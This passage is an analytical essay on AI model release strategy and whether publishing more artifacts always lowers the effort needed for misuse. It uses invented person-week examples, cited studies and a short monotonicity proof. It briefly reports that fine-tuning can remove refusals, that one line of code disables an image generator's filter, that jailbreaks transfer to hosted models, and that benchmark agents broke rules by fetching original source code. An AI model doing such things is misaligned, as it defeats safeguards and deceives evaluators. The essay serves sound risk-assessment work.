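# Whether Releasing More of an AI Model Always Makes Misuse Easier

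## What can be released, and what release-risk models try to predict

A company that trains a large AI model produces the numbers that make up the model (its weights), several bodies of code, training data, and documentation. It can publish all, some or none of these, or keep everything on its own servers and let outsiders use the model remotely. Researchers who estimate the risks of this choice usually assume that each additional item a developer publishes makes the model easier to misuse. A release-risk model is an attempt to work out how much easier, for whom, and what damage follows. Some of these risk models are sets of equations, and others are little more than a coloured chart.

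The choice drew wide attention in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back its larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote better, so OpenAI released four sizes in steps: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between steps it watched online forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding. Two students at Brown University built and published a similar model during this period, partly to show that they could. OpenAI came to accept that motivated actors could reproduce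 its results even if it withheld the largest version.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that published research helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect on misuse depends on which group gains more. They also pointed out that publication comes in degrees. A researcher can publish only the basic insight, or add detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and finally easy-to-use tools.

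### The artifacts

An artifact is anything published that helps others run, rebuild or change a model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, went through the components of a model and asked what each one lets an outsider do. With adapters added, the main entries are these:

| Artifact | What it is | What it lets a person do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The final values of the model's parameters, which turn an input into an output | Nothing alone; with the architecture, run the model or train it further at very low computing cost |
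| Architecture | Code that lays out the model's structure | Understand how to build similar models; put the weights to use |
| Inference code | Code that runs the trained model, often with safety filters attached | Get outputs, build the model into a product, see how the filters work |
| Training code | Code that adjusts the weights during training | Train the model from scratch, given data and computing power |
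| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Study what went into the model; with the architecture and training code, train it again |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves | Give one's own copy of the model a new skill or habit without doing the training |
| Documentation | Technical papers, descriptions of the model and data, training settings and logs | Skip much of the trial and error in running or rebuilding the model |

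These items save very different amounts of work. Inference code saves little, because other developers can write their own or have a chatbot write it. Weights save a great deal, because whoever downloads them gets a trained model without paying for the training. Training the Llama 2 family of models took Meta 3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, price at about $6 million at the rental rates of the time. Someone who has only the training code still has to find the data and pay for the processor time.

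People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a hospital's records or a minority language, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Some safeguards are even easier to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of inference code.

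Seger and colleagues write that "the more model components that are publicly released, the easier it is" for others to reproduce, modify and use the model. But nearly every entry in their list has a condition, such as weights needing an architecture or training code needing data. Artifacts are complementary when having them together is worth more to an attacker than the sum of their separate values. They are redundant when having one makes another worth less. For example, training code is worth less to someone who already has the finished weights and only wants to run the model. Seger and colleagues thought that the risks depend on specific combinations of components, and called for a research project to map what each combination makes possible.

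### Hosted access and the gradient of release

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users reach the model through a web page or an API, which lets their programs send it requests. The developer can log and limit requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, which the developer can inspect before training.

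Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, whether or not the code and data come with them. Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set them apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer can't take them back, and the developer can't monitor how they are used. Limits on who may download weights have not held up well. In early 2023, Meta meant to give the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating online within about a week.

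Hosted models can also be misused, because users find prompts that get past their safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed on two open models and that also worked against the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. One developer's release can therefore make another developer's model easier to misuse.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Google's image generator Imagen is an example of a fully closed system. The next levels are gradual or staged release (GPT-2), hosted access through a simple interface (the image generator Midjourney), access through an API (GPT-3), and downloadable systems that lack some component such as the training data. For a fully open system, such as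 the language model BLOOM, the developer publishes everything. As systems become more open, outsiders can audit them more easily and developers have less control over the risks.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) turns a similar gradient into a risk chart with seven levels of access, one of which is the publication of a technical paper. The risk of malicious use is rated low for a closed model or a paper, low-medium for hosted queries, medium for deeper API access, medium-high for downloadable models and high for fully open ones. These ratings are estimates based on existing research and the judgement of a working group of experts, not measurements. Some other risks in the chart do not rise steadily with access. The risk that a model reinforces social bias is medium-high for a closed model, low for a published paper, high for hosted queries (because a very large public then receives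 the biased output) and medium once outsiders can download and examine the model.

A model's position on the gradient shows only what is available, not whether a given person can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides a person's ability to use a model into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, such as working in their language). By the paper's figures for early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, required at least eight top-end graphics processors at roughly $25,000 each, and twelve to run it at full precision with its longest inputs. That comes to between $200,000 and $300,000 before the cost of servers, though users could also rent the machines. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained a much smaller model to imitate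 its large reasoning model, and the smaller one ran on a personal computer.

A closed model with a good chat window may be easier for an unskilled person to use than open weights. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who had used ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025.

### The chain from release to decision

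The release set, R, is the collection of artifacts available to the public at a given time. Judging whether a change in R was wise takes several steps, and arguments about openness often skip one or two of them.

Friction, written F(R), is the total effort in money, time, skill and compute (computing power) that a particular would-be attacker needs to get a dangerous capability working. It varies greatly between actors. With the same published files, one actor can need only a weekend's work while another can't get the capability working at all. In 2019, OpenAI's analysts sorted possible abusers of GPT-2 into low-skilled individuals, people with moderate programming ability, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes classifying actors by six attributes: technical sophistication,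 knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

Misuse opportunity, written M(R), is the number of actors for whom misuse is feasible and worthwhile despite the friction. This number may stay the same if friction falls only for people who could already misuse the model or who are still far from being able to.

Harm, written H(R), is the damage that results once defenders have acted, and it can fall while opportunity rises. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the example of publishing flaws in ordinary software, which tells more people about a flaw but often lets the vendor write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Suppose ten people know of a flaw and half of them use it successfully. After publication, forty people find it worth trying, but the fix has reached most machines and only one attempt in twenty works. Opportunity has grown fourfold,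 while successful attacks have dropped from five to two. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research behaves like this, since some misuses have no easy fix. Still, the example shows that evidence of greater opportunity is not enough to establish greater harm.

The last step is the release decision, which requires a baseline for judging harm. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, other open models and older technology already allow. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea, in which an analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six studies are not necessarily wrong, but they could not establish an added risk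 by themselves.

The US government adopted a similar test. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the Department of Commerce, counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from comparable closed models, exceeds the risk from other technologies and less capable AI models, and goes beyond what the weights already in circulation allow. The agency added that distributing another unsafe model is not wise just because others exist. A substitute is a comparable capability from another source, such as a rival's open model, theft or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Each new substitute changes the baseline for marginal risk.

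Developers usually have more than two release options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of open-weight release, lets a release committee choose among hosted access, selected pre-release, safeguarded weights and no weight release. Developers can reverse only some of these choices. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

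### Adding an artifact, and exchanging one release for another

A quantity is monotone if it never moves in the opposite direction. A child's height is monotone in age: it may stand still for some months, but it does not go down. The child's weight is not, because an illness can take off a kilo. Friction is monotone if adding an artifact never raises it. In symbols, if R′ contains everything in R and perhaps more, then

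F(R′) ≤ F(R).

The full assumption of "more release, more risk" also claims that opportunity and harm are each at least as great under R′ as under R, or M(R′) ≥ M(R) and H(R′) ≥ H(R). Each claim needs its own defence. The software flaw in the example above is a counterexample to the claim about harm but not to the claim about opportunity.

All three inequalities compare nested releases, in which the larger set is the smaller set plus something. GPT-2's stages were nested because each new model size was added to those already public. In May 2019, OpenAI also released a collection of GPT-2's outputs to help people train detectors of machine-written text, so even an item meant mainly for defenders counts as more release. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 components into three classes that are also nested. The lowest requires the architecture, the final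 weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds code for training, inference and evaluation, and the highest adds the datasets and the intermediate versions of the weights. The claim about friction is most plausible for steps like these, although even here it depends on conditions about the attacker and the artifact.

Many real release choices are not nested, meaning that neither option gives users everything the other does. For example, a developer may have to choose between offering hosted fine-tuning and releasing downloadable weights without the training data. Hosted fine-tuning gives users the developer's hardware and software, but the developer can scrutinize what they do. Users can run downloaded weights without that scrutiny, but they must supply their own hardware. An amateur who owns no suitable machines, and whose training examples look harmless, may find the hosted service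 easier to misuse. A well-funded group whose examples would alert the developer at once would rather have the weights. Which option makes misuse easier therefore depends on whom the developer is worried about. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights and closes its hosted service on the same day has replaced one kind of access with another.

The gradient of release mixes steps that add components to what is already public with steps that do not. In Brammer's chart, the risk from capabilities that the developer did not foresee falls from low-medium for a published paper back to low for hosted queries. This drop is not a counterexample to monotonicity, because the step does not add queries to the paper. A user who can query a model does not automatically receive the paper. Only the final step, from downloadable to fully open, clearly adds components to what is already public. Open weights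 may well be riskier than an API, but showing this requires comparing the two for a particular kind of attacker.

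## Why an extra artifact cannot raise one attacker's lowest cost, under four assumptions

Suppose a developer has published some files and is considering adding one more. An attacker who could already build a dangerous capability can ignore the new file and build it the same way as before, so the attacker's lowest cost cannot go up. Release-risk models commonly rely on this argument without spelling it out. Seger and colleagues assert the conclusion in prose, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds it into its equations, but neither presents it as a general theorem. The short proof below is a simplified statement of what such models share.

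*Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes that an actor can seek a substitute for a withheld model through several independent channels and waits only until the first one succeeds. Each channel has a constant yearly rate, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. The paper's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so they wait about 1.05 years on average. Adding a channel with a rate of 0.30 would shorten this to 0.8 years, and no added channel, however poor, can lengthen it. After a release, an actor begins to use the capability when it obtains a substitute or gets the published weights working, whichever comes first. Weights that take a long time to set up don't slow the actor down, because the search for a substitute continues in the meantime.

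### The definition and the proof

A route is a complete way for a particular actor to get from what it has now to a working capability. One route might be to train a model from scratch, collect specialised data and fine-tune the model on it. Another might start from downloaded weights. Write P(R) for the set of routes open to the actor when the release set R is public, and c(p) for the cost of a route p in a single unit, such as person-weeks. Friction is the cost of the cheapest route:

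F(R) = min { c(p) : p ∈ P(R) }.

If no route is open, F(R) is infinite.

Now let R′ contain everything in R and perhaps more. Call the cheapest route under R p\*. Everything that p\* requires is still available under R′, so p\* also belongs to P(R′), and it costs the same as before. The minimum over a set cannot exceed the cost of any member of the set. Hence

F(R′) ≤ c(p\*) = F(R).

If F(R) was infinite to begin with, the inequality holds trivially.

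This is a weak result. Friction may stay the same, as it does when someone puts a second copy of the same weights on another website. The proof also doesn't show how large any fall would be, since the inequality holds whether an artifact saves an attacker ten minutes or ten years.

### What the proof takes for granted

The route p\* stays open at its old cost only if the attacker can ignore unwanted artifacts without extra effort, which economists call free disposal. Suppose an attacker can write a training pipeline in 5 person-weeks, and a developer publishes one that would take 6 to adapt. The attacker writes its own, so the cost of this stage remains 5 person-weeks. Free disposal fails if an artifact hinders people who don't want it, for example when corrupted files get mixed in with good files they would have collected anyway.

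The argument also assumes that the attacker knows how good each artifact is. Suppose that assembling some data takes 15 person-weeks, and that someone publishes a dataset that takes 4 person-weeks to clean and then turns out to be usable half the time. Trying it is a reasonable bet, because the expected effort is 4 weeks plus half of 15, or 11.5. But half of the attackers who try it will spend 19 weeks instead of 15. Their lowest possible cost, F(R), is still 15 and has not risen, but they have spent more than that. Knowing each artifact's quality in advance would let them choose the route that achieves the minimum in the formula.

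The proof assumes that nothing else in the world reacts to the release. It gives p\* the same cost under R and R′, which would be wrong if, say, a laboratory supplier responded by screening its orders more strictly, or if defenders used the released model to close the weakness that p\* exploits. The inequality compares costs at the same moment with and without the extra artifact, because costs also change over time for reasons unrelated to a release. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000 because chips and algorithms had improved. Someone who compared friction before and after a release in those years could easily have credited the release with savings that came from elsewhere.

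Finally, the release sets must be nested, meaning that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. If the developer withdraws something while adding the extra artifact, p\* may have depended on the withdrawn item, and the proof no longer applies.

### Eight release sets

An invented example shows what the inequality does and doesn't establish. An attacker who wants a model that is good at some hazardous task must complete three stages. Building a base model takes 80 person-weeks, assembling the hazardous data takes 15, and writing the training pipeline takes 5. Published weights (W) reduce the first figure to 0, published data (D) reduce the second to 0, and published code (C) reduces the third to 1, because the attacker still has to get the code running. The last column of the table adds another attacker, a company that already has a comparable base model and needs the same amount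 of work for the other two stages.

| Public artifacts | Friction for an attacker starting from nothing (person-weeks) | Friction for an attacker with its own base model (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| C | 96 | 16 |
| D | 85 | 5 |
| D and C | 81 | 1 |
| W | 20 | 20 |
| W and C | 16 | 16 |
| W and D | 5 | 5 |
| W, D and C | 1 | 1 |

At each stage, the attacker who starts from nothing can either do the work or use the published artifact. With all three artifacts public, there are eight routes, including the original one that costs 100. Nobody would choose that route, but the proof requires only that it remain available. Adding an artifact never raises a number in either column. For the company with its own base model, adding W never changes the number.

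Eight release sets make 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one set contains the other, and the proof shows that the larger set leaves an attacker with no more work than the smaller one. The proof doesn't rank the other nine pairs, which include publishing D and C together versus publishing W alone. The attacker who starts from nothing still needs 81 person-weeks of work if D and C are published, but only 20 if W is. A rule that scored releases by counting their artifacts would therefore wrongly rate D and C as the release that makes misuse easier for this attacker.

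The company with its own base model needs one more week of work if D and C are released, and 20 weeks if W is released. This reverses the order for the other attacker, so no single ranking of the two releases is right for both.

The weights save the attacker a lot in the example, as they would most outsiders. In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million, and thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could realistically train one from published code. They also note that the code a developer used to clean, label and load its data reduces the work of reproducing the weights, though this saving is smaller. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different artifacts help different people. Code is especially useful to less capable actors, because a capable group can often reconstruct it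 from the scientific paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford the training, and a strong scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that would not quite have reached it themselves.

In the table, each artifact saves a given attacker the same amount whatever else is public, so the savings add up. An attacker with a limited budget may still find W and D useful only together.

### Better information for one person, and for everyone

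Statistics has an older theorem of the same form. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) considered a person who sees the result of an experiment and then chooses an action without knowing which of several possible states of the world is the true one. The loss depends on the action and the true state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every such decision problem, the person can achieve with it every combination of expected losses across the states that they could achieve with the other. These achievable losses correspond to the routes. Switching to the more informative experiment therefore never raises the lowest average loss the person can achieve, whatever weights they give the states, or the lowest worst-case loss they can achieve.

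Blackwell also showed that one experiment is more informative than another if its result can be used to imitate the other's. For example, someone with a precise thermometer can imitate a less precise one by adding random noise to the readings. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves that the two ways of comparing experiments are equivalent, and the proof does not require a finite number of outcomes.

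Suppose the publisher of the dataset of unknown quality adds documentation that reveals whether the data are usable. The attacker now spends 4 weeks if they are and 15 if they aren't, so the expected time drops from 11.5 weeks to 9.5. The guarantee concerns expected losses, and it depends on the attacker having the right probabilities. If only one such dataset in ten is usable, trying an undocumented one takes 17.5 weeks on average, but an attacker who believes the chance is one half will try it anyway.

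Computer security has adopted the same principle in quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about a secret. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) lists monotonicity among the field's axioms. Monotonicity here means that observing an output does not decrease the secret's vulnerability. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) proves a version for a single observation and interprets it as a rational adversary's preference for having the extra knowledge.

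The argument so far applies to one decision-maker whose surroundings stay the same. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, asked what happens when everyone learns the same thing at once. He imagined a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 units later, depending on which of two states occurs. They can trade claims to future corn. If one person secretly learns which state is coming, that person can sell claims on the other state to people who still think it might occur. In his example, this raises the person's expected utility, a measure of satisfaction, from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it, the price of those claims immediately drops to zero, so nobody gains by selling them and everyone's expected utility stays at 9.54.

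It can also do harm. Suppose one farmer's field yields 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another farmer's field does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers don't know what is coming, they can agree to split the harvest, and each is sure of 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they have agreed, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which is worse for anyone who dislikes risk. A farmer could ignore the forecast but can't make the other ignore it. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

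His result applies to an economy in which people can only exchange what they already have. If they can also change what they produce, public information has a benefit to weigh against the added risk. Farmers who know that a dry year is coming, for example, can plant for it. The reason for suppressing the news also no longer applies if people have already traded to their preferred positions when it arrives.

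Like Blackwell's theorem, the proof about friction concerns a single decision-maker. It holds when an attacker gains an artifact and everybody else carries on as before, which is roughly what happens when a thief copies a model's weights without anyone noticing. That condition may not hold after a public release, because banks and software companies may download the weights too.

### Attackers who never lose ground

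A related, more practical example comes from network security, where researchers explicitly assumed monotonicity and explained why. Attackers usually break into a network through a chain of steps, each of which makes the next one possible, and an attack graph represents such chains. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik described a network in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* as a list of facts that are either true or false, such as "the attacker can run commands on machine 1" or "machine 2 trusts machine 1". An exploit has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true. They assumed that a precondition, once satisfied, never becomes unsatisfied, so an attacker who has gained a privilege keeps it and never has to backtrack.

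The reason was computing time. A previous method used a model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach. On a network with five machines and eight exploits, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. The description of that network had 229 true-or-false facts. If facts can switch back and forth, the analysis may have to consider every combination, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. If facts can only change from false to true, the analyst can start with what is true at the start, apply every exploit whose preconditions hold, add the results, and repeat. The process stops when a round adds no new facts, so it can't take more rounds than there are facts. Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes for the same network, and the work grew polynomially with the size of the network instead of exponentially.

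Ammann and colleagues acknowledged cases that don't fit the assumption. One exploit forwards traffic through a port on an intermediate machine, so the attacker can't use that port for another target at the same time. Another crashes the service through which the attacker got in. A third, called "code green", installs a patch on the victim's machine that keeps other attackers out. They argued that a clever attacker can work around each of these, by switching the port back and forth or restarting the service. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers (people hired to break into networks), and had found none for which the assumption was less plausible than for these. They left out the possibility that an exploit gets the attacker caught.

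Such results are best read as being about one attacker, because the attacker who installs the patch in "code green" loses nothing, but the patch closes a route for all the others. The more recent *SPEAR* (2025), a system for analysing attack graphs, relaxes the assumption because it rules out an attacker who returns to a machine visited earlier, as intruders may do when they move sideways through a network. The system is still designed to scale to large networks.

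Analysts of AI releases have a similar motive for assuming monotonicity, since the number of possible releases also doubles with every item. The Model Openness Framework's 17 components can form 131,072 release sets, and no developer will test them all. Under monotone friction, one finding applies to many sets. Suppose a committee requires at least 30 person-weeks of friction for the attacker who starts from nothing. If it finds that releasing W alone leaves only 20, it can reject every release that includes W without examining each one. A developer can also give its testers everything it might ever publish. If they still can't produce the capability within the limit, then an equally skilled attacker with fewer artifacts can't either.

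That inference depends on its assumptions. If the testers spend three weeks on a published pipeline that doesn't work, their result overstates how hard misuse is for an attacker who never had the pipeline and wrote one in five days. After testing the largest release, the developer would then approve a smaller one that is easier to misuse.

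## How weights, code and data combine

Releasing an extra artifact can't make misuse harder, but how much easier it makes misuse, if at all, depends partly on what else is public.

Let v(R) be the value of a release set R to one attacker. This could be the number of person-weeks that R saves, or simply 1 if R puts the capability within the attacker's reach and 0 if it doesn't. The gain from adding an artifact a to a set S is v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S), where S ∪ {a} means S together with a. Suppose the gain never shrinks as more becomes public:

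v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)

whenever T contains everything in S and a belongs to neither. Mathematicians then call v supermodular, and complementary artifacts behave this way: a left shoe is worth more to someone who already has the right one. If the inequality runs the other way, v is submodular, and each artifact is worth less, or at least no more, when others are already available. Redundant artifacts follow this pattern, like a second umbrella.

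*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes research that combines complementary artifacts by merging two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, one trained on a language and the other on a task. The merged model can do the task in that language, which may be useful when nobody has training examples for the combination.

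### A budget of ten person-weeks

In the table of eight release sets, the person-weeks saved by releasing weights (W), hazardous data (D) and code (C) add up, so by that measure no two of them are complementary or redundant. But suppose the attacker who starts from nothing gives up on any project that takes more than 10 person-weeks. The work takes 85 person-weeks if only D is public, 20 if only W is, and 5 if both are. Of the eight sets, only W with D, or all three artifacts, bring it within the limit. Publishing D therefore makes the project feasible for this attacker only if W is also public. W and D are complementary here only because of the limit, since the table contains no technical link between weights and data.

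Attackers with more time to spend would see the same files differently:

| Budget (person-weeks) | Release sets that make the project feasible | How W and D relate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | W and D, with or without C | Complementary: the attacker needs both |
| 16 | W with D, C or both | The attacker needs W, and either D or C completes it |
| 20 | Every set that includes W | W is enough, and D adds nothing |
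| 85 | Every set that includes W or D | Redundant: either one is enough |

By contrast, the company with its own base model needs only D on a budget of 10 person-weeks. Whether two artifacts are complementary therefore depends on who is using them.

### Reviewing one artifact at a time

Suppose a committee approves any artifact unless releasing it would bring the project within 10 person-weeks for the attacker who starts from nothing. The committee approves whichever of D and W comes up first and later refuses the other. It approves C in either case. Under the same rule, the attacker faces 81 person-weeks of work after one sequence and 16 after the other.

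The rule can also fail completely. If two panels review W and D at the same time, each comparing its artifact with what is already public, both will approve and friction will drop to 5. The same can happen without carelessness when the artifacts belong to different organisations. A company may release weights after checking that no suitable dataset exists, and a university may then release one without thinking about the weights.

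An earlier release can become more useful later, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. As Seger and colleagues note, Meta had published the training and inference code but not the weights, so few outsiders could run a comparable model with that code until the weights leaked. Reviewers assessing the code alone would have had to foresee the leak. A committee can reduce this problem by testing each artifact together with everything that is already public, awaiting approval or likely to be published soon by others, although predicting what others will publish is partly guesswork.

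In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit that does not depend on order. An analyst lists every order in which the artifacts could appear, records how much each artifact adds at its turn, and averages those amounts for each artifact. On a budget of 10 person-weeks, the project becomes feasible once both W and D have appeared. W is the later of the two in three of the six possible orders and D is in the other three, so each has a Shapley value of one half, and C has zero. The values always add up to the total effect, which makes them a reasonable way to divide responsibility among several publishers.

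These values are a poor guide to what to withhold. An attacker with 85 person-weeks can complete the project once either W or D is released. Each comes before the other in three of the possible release orders, so the values are the same as for an attacker with 10 person-weeks. Yet withholding either artifact stops the attacker with 10 person-weeks, while stopping the one with 85 requires withholding both. The values also average over orders that can no longer occur. Once W is on the internet, publishing D gives the attacker with 10 person-weeks the whole capability, not half of it.

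### Work that can proceed in parallel

Person-weeks measure labour, but an attacker with several helpers may care more about how long the project takes. Suppose three people each take one stage and work at the same time. If nothing is public, they finish after 80 weeks, when the longest stage ends. Publishing D saves them 15 person-weeks of labour, but they still finish after 80 weeks. Once W is public, the longest remaining stage is data collection, which takes 15 weeks, and publishing D cuts the wait to the 5 weeks needed for the pipeline. For one person doing the stages in sequence, D saves 15 weeks whether or not W is public.

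Parallel prerequisites are the reverse of the alternative channels in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, where an actor waits only for the fastest.

Dividing work among AI agents takes extra money and time, even though an attacker can seemingly use as many agents as it can pay for. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent assign parts of a programming task to other agents. The teams produced better programs than a single agent, but cost three to seven times as much. In the main comparison, they also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, partly because the lead agent had to wait for reports and combine them.

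Where extra agents helped most depended on what the team had received. When it had only a working program and its documentation, they helped most with exploring and planning. In a second set of tasks, the team also had the file layout, function outlines and tests, and extra agents helped most with writing code. Those 16 tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion by themselves, but the result is what we would expect if publishing a design moves the bottleneck to the next stage.

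### How much friction withheld code still adds

Inference code is usually redundant once the weights and architecture are public. The architecture determines which calculations the program must perform, and Seger and colleagues point out that new code can run the model without matching the developer's original. Chan and colleagues add that code for running and fine-tuning a model usually comes with the weights or is straightforward to write.

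Coding agents have made it even easier to write the code that runs a model's weights. In January 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, reported that the agent Claude Code had taken five minutes to write a C library for running a family of small text models. The library had 700 lines, gave the same output as the existing version and ran about 15% slower. Later that month, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described how Sanfilippo had used Claude to write code for FLUX.2-klein-4B, an image generator whose weights had come out three days earlier. In May, with help from GPT-5.5, Sanfilippo spent a week of 14-hour days building an engine that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model, on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory.

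These are an expert's accounts of his own projects, and he thought the week-long one still required skill in directing the AI. He could also draw on a lot of public work, so his experience doesn't show how long it would take to run weights whose architecture was secret. Elsewhere antirez notes that new models keep appearing with slightly different inference steps and some existing code handles long inputs inefficiently. Even so, withholding ordinary inference code would delay a capable attacker by days at most in cases like the first two.

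Code that contains a new method is harder to replace. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, using the materials released with each paper. The strongest agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. Another agent reproduced 15% of the papers without code. The missing code may not account for the whole gap, because the three groups contained different papers and researchers who share their code may also explain their methods better.

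The agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 processor-hours available to them, so computing power was not what limited them. Their most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any of it against the paper's figures, which a competent supervisor could correct. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money, so stronger agents might well have done better. Full reproduction was not routine even with human help, though. At a 2026 event described in Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a large conference. They fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers, a stricter standard than matching a single result, and found false or disputed claims in 23%.

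Large programs were also difficult to rebuild in early 2026. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to recreate from a working copy and its documentation, with no internet access. Half of the originals had more than 8,600 lines of code. No model passed every test for any program, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs, at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt. Agents have improved a great deal since then. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, the three stronger models tested broke the rules on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. A real attacker would be free to do this, so withholding code does little to slow them if similar code is already online.

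Making code easier to write also makes the other artifacts more dangerous. In the table, writing the training pipeline takes 5 person-weeks. If an agent reduces this to 1, publishing C no longer saves any work. But an attacker who has W now needs 16 person-weeks instead of 20 without any published code, so W alone is enough for someone with 16 person-weeks available. A developer that released weights and relied on withholding code to stop this attacker would lose that protection without releasing anything more.

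### What no developer releases

Using a model's released weights, code or data can also require internal software, hardware and expertise. Published code may depend on software libraries that exist only inside one company, according to Solaiman and colleagues. By their early-2025 figures, fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or 41 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Those processors would cost about $1 million. Seger and colleagues also list tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of engineers at AI companies, which is often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

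These bottlenecks can shift. Chan and colleagues cite a method that cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold, so three of those processors might be enough. The method was published separately from any particular model, so a developer's estimate of who can fine-tune its weights may go out of date even if its release doesn't change.

For a physical attack, the bottleneck may be laboratory skill or materials. Suppose the attacker with a budget of 10 person-weeks also needs 12 person-weeks of laboratory work that no file can replace. The attack is then infeasible whatever the developer releases. If every would-be attacker is in this position, releasing more artifacts reduces friction but does not increase misuse opportunity.

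If the laboratory work takes 8 person-weeks instead, the attacker has 2 left for everything else. With the weights and data, the remaining work still takes 5 person-weeks, which is too long, but with the code as well it takes only 1. Adding the code, which made no difference to this attacker before, now makes the attack possible.

A flat result can also be temporary. If the attacker hires a technician who reduces the laboratory work from 12 person-weeks to 5, W and D become enough, and a developer that published them while they seemed harmless can't take them back. The model itself may also reduce the laboratory work. Chan and colleagues worried that fine-tuned models could coach small groups through a chemical attack, although they thought the models of 2023 were not much help with this. If a later model is much more helpful, a risk estimate that still assumes 12 person-weeks of laboratory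 work will be too low.

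## Experiments on releasing weights while withholding training data

In the invented example, an attacker with 10 person-weeks needed both the weights and the hazardous data. Researchers have been able to study this situation because some developers rely on attackers needing both as a safeguard. Before training a model whose weights they plan to publish, they remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, a practice known as data filtering. Anyone who downloads the weights gets a capable model that was not trained on the subject, and must fine-tune it to add that knowledge. The effort this takes shows how much friction the missing data add for someone who already has the weights.

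A developer can withhold data from a model by not training on it, or from the public by not publishing it. The experiments mostly vary what the model is trained on. The researchers who attacked models trained on filtered data usually already had the data that had been removed, so their figures don't include the effort of finding it.

### A language model that skipped the biology

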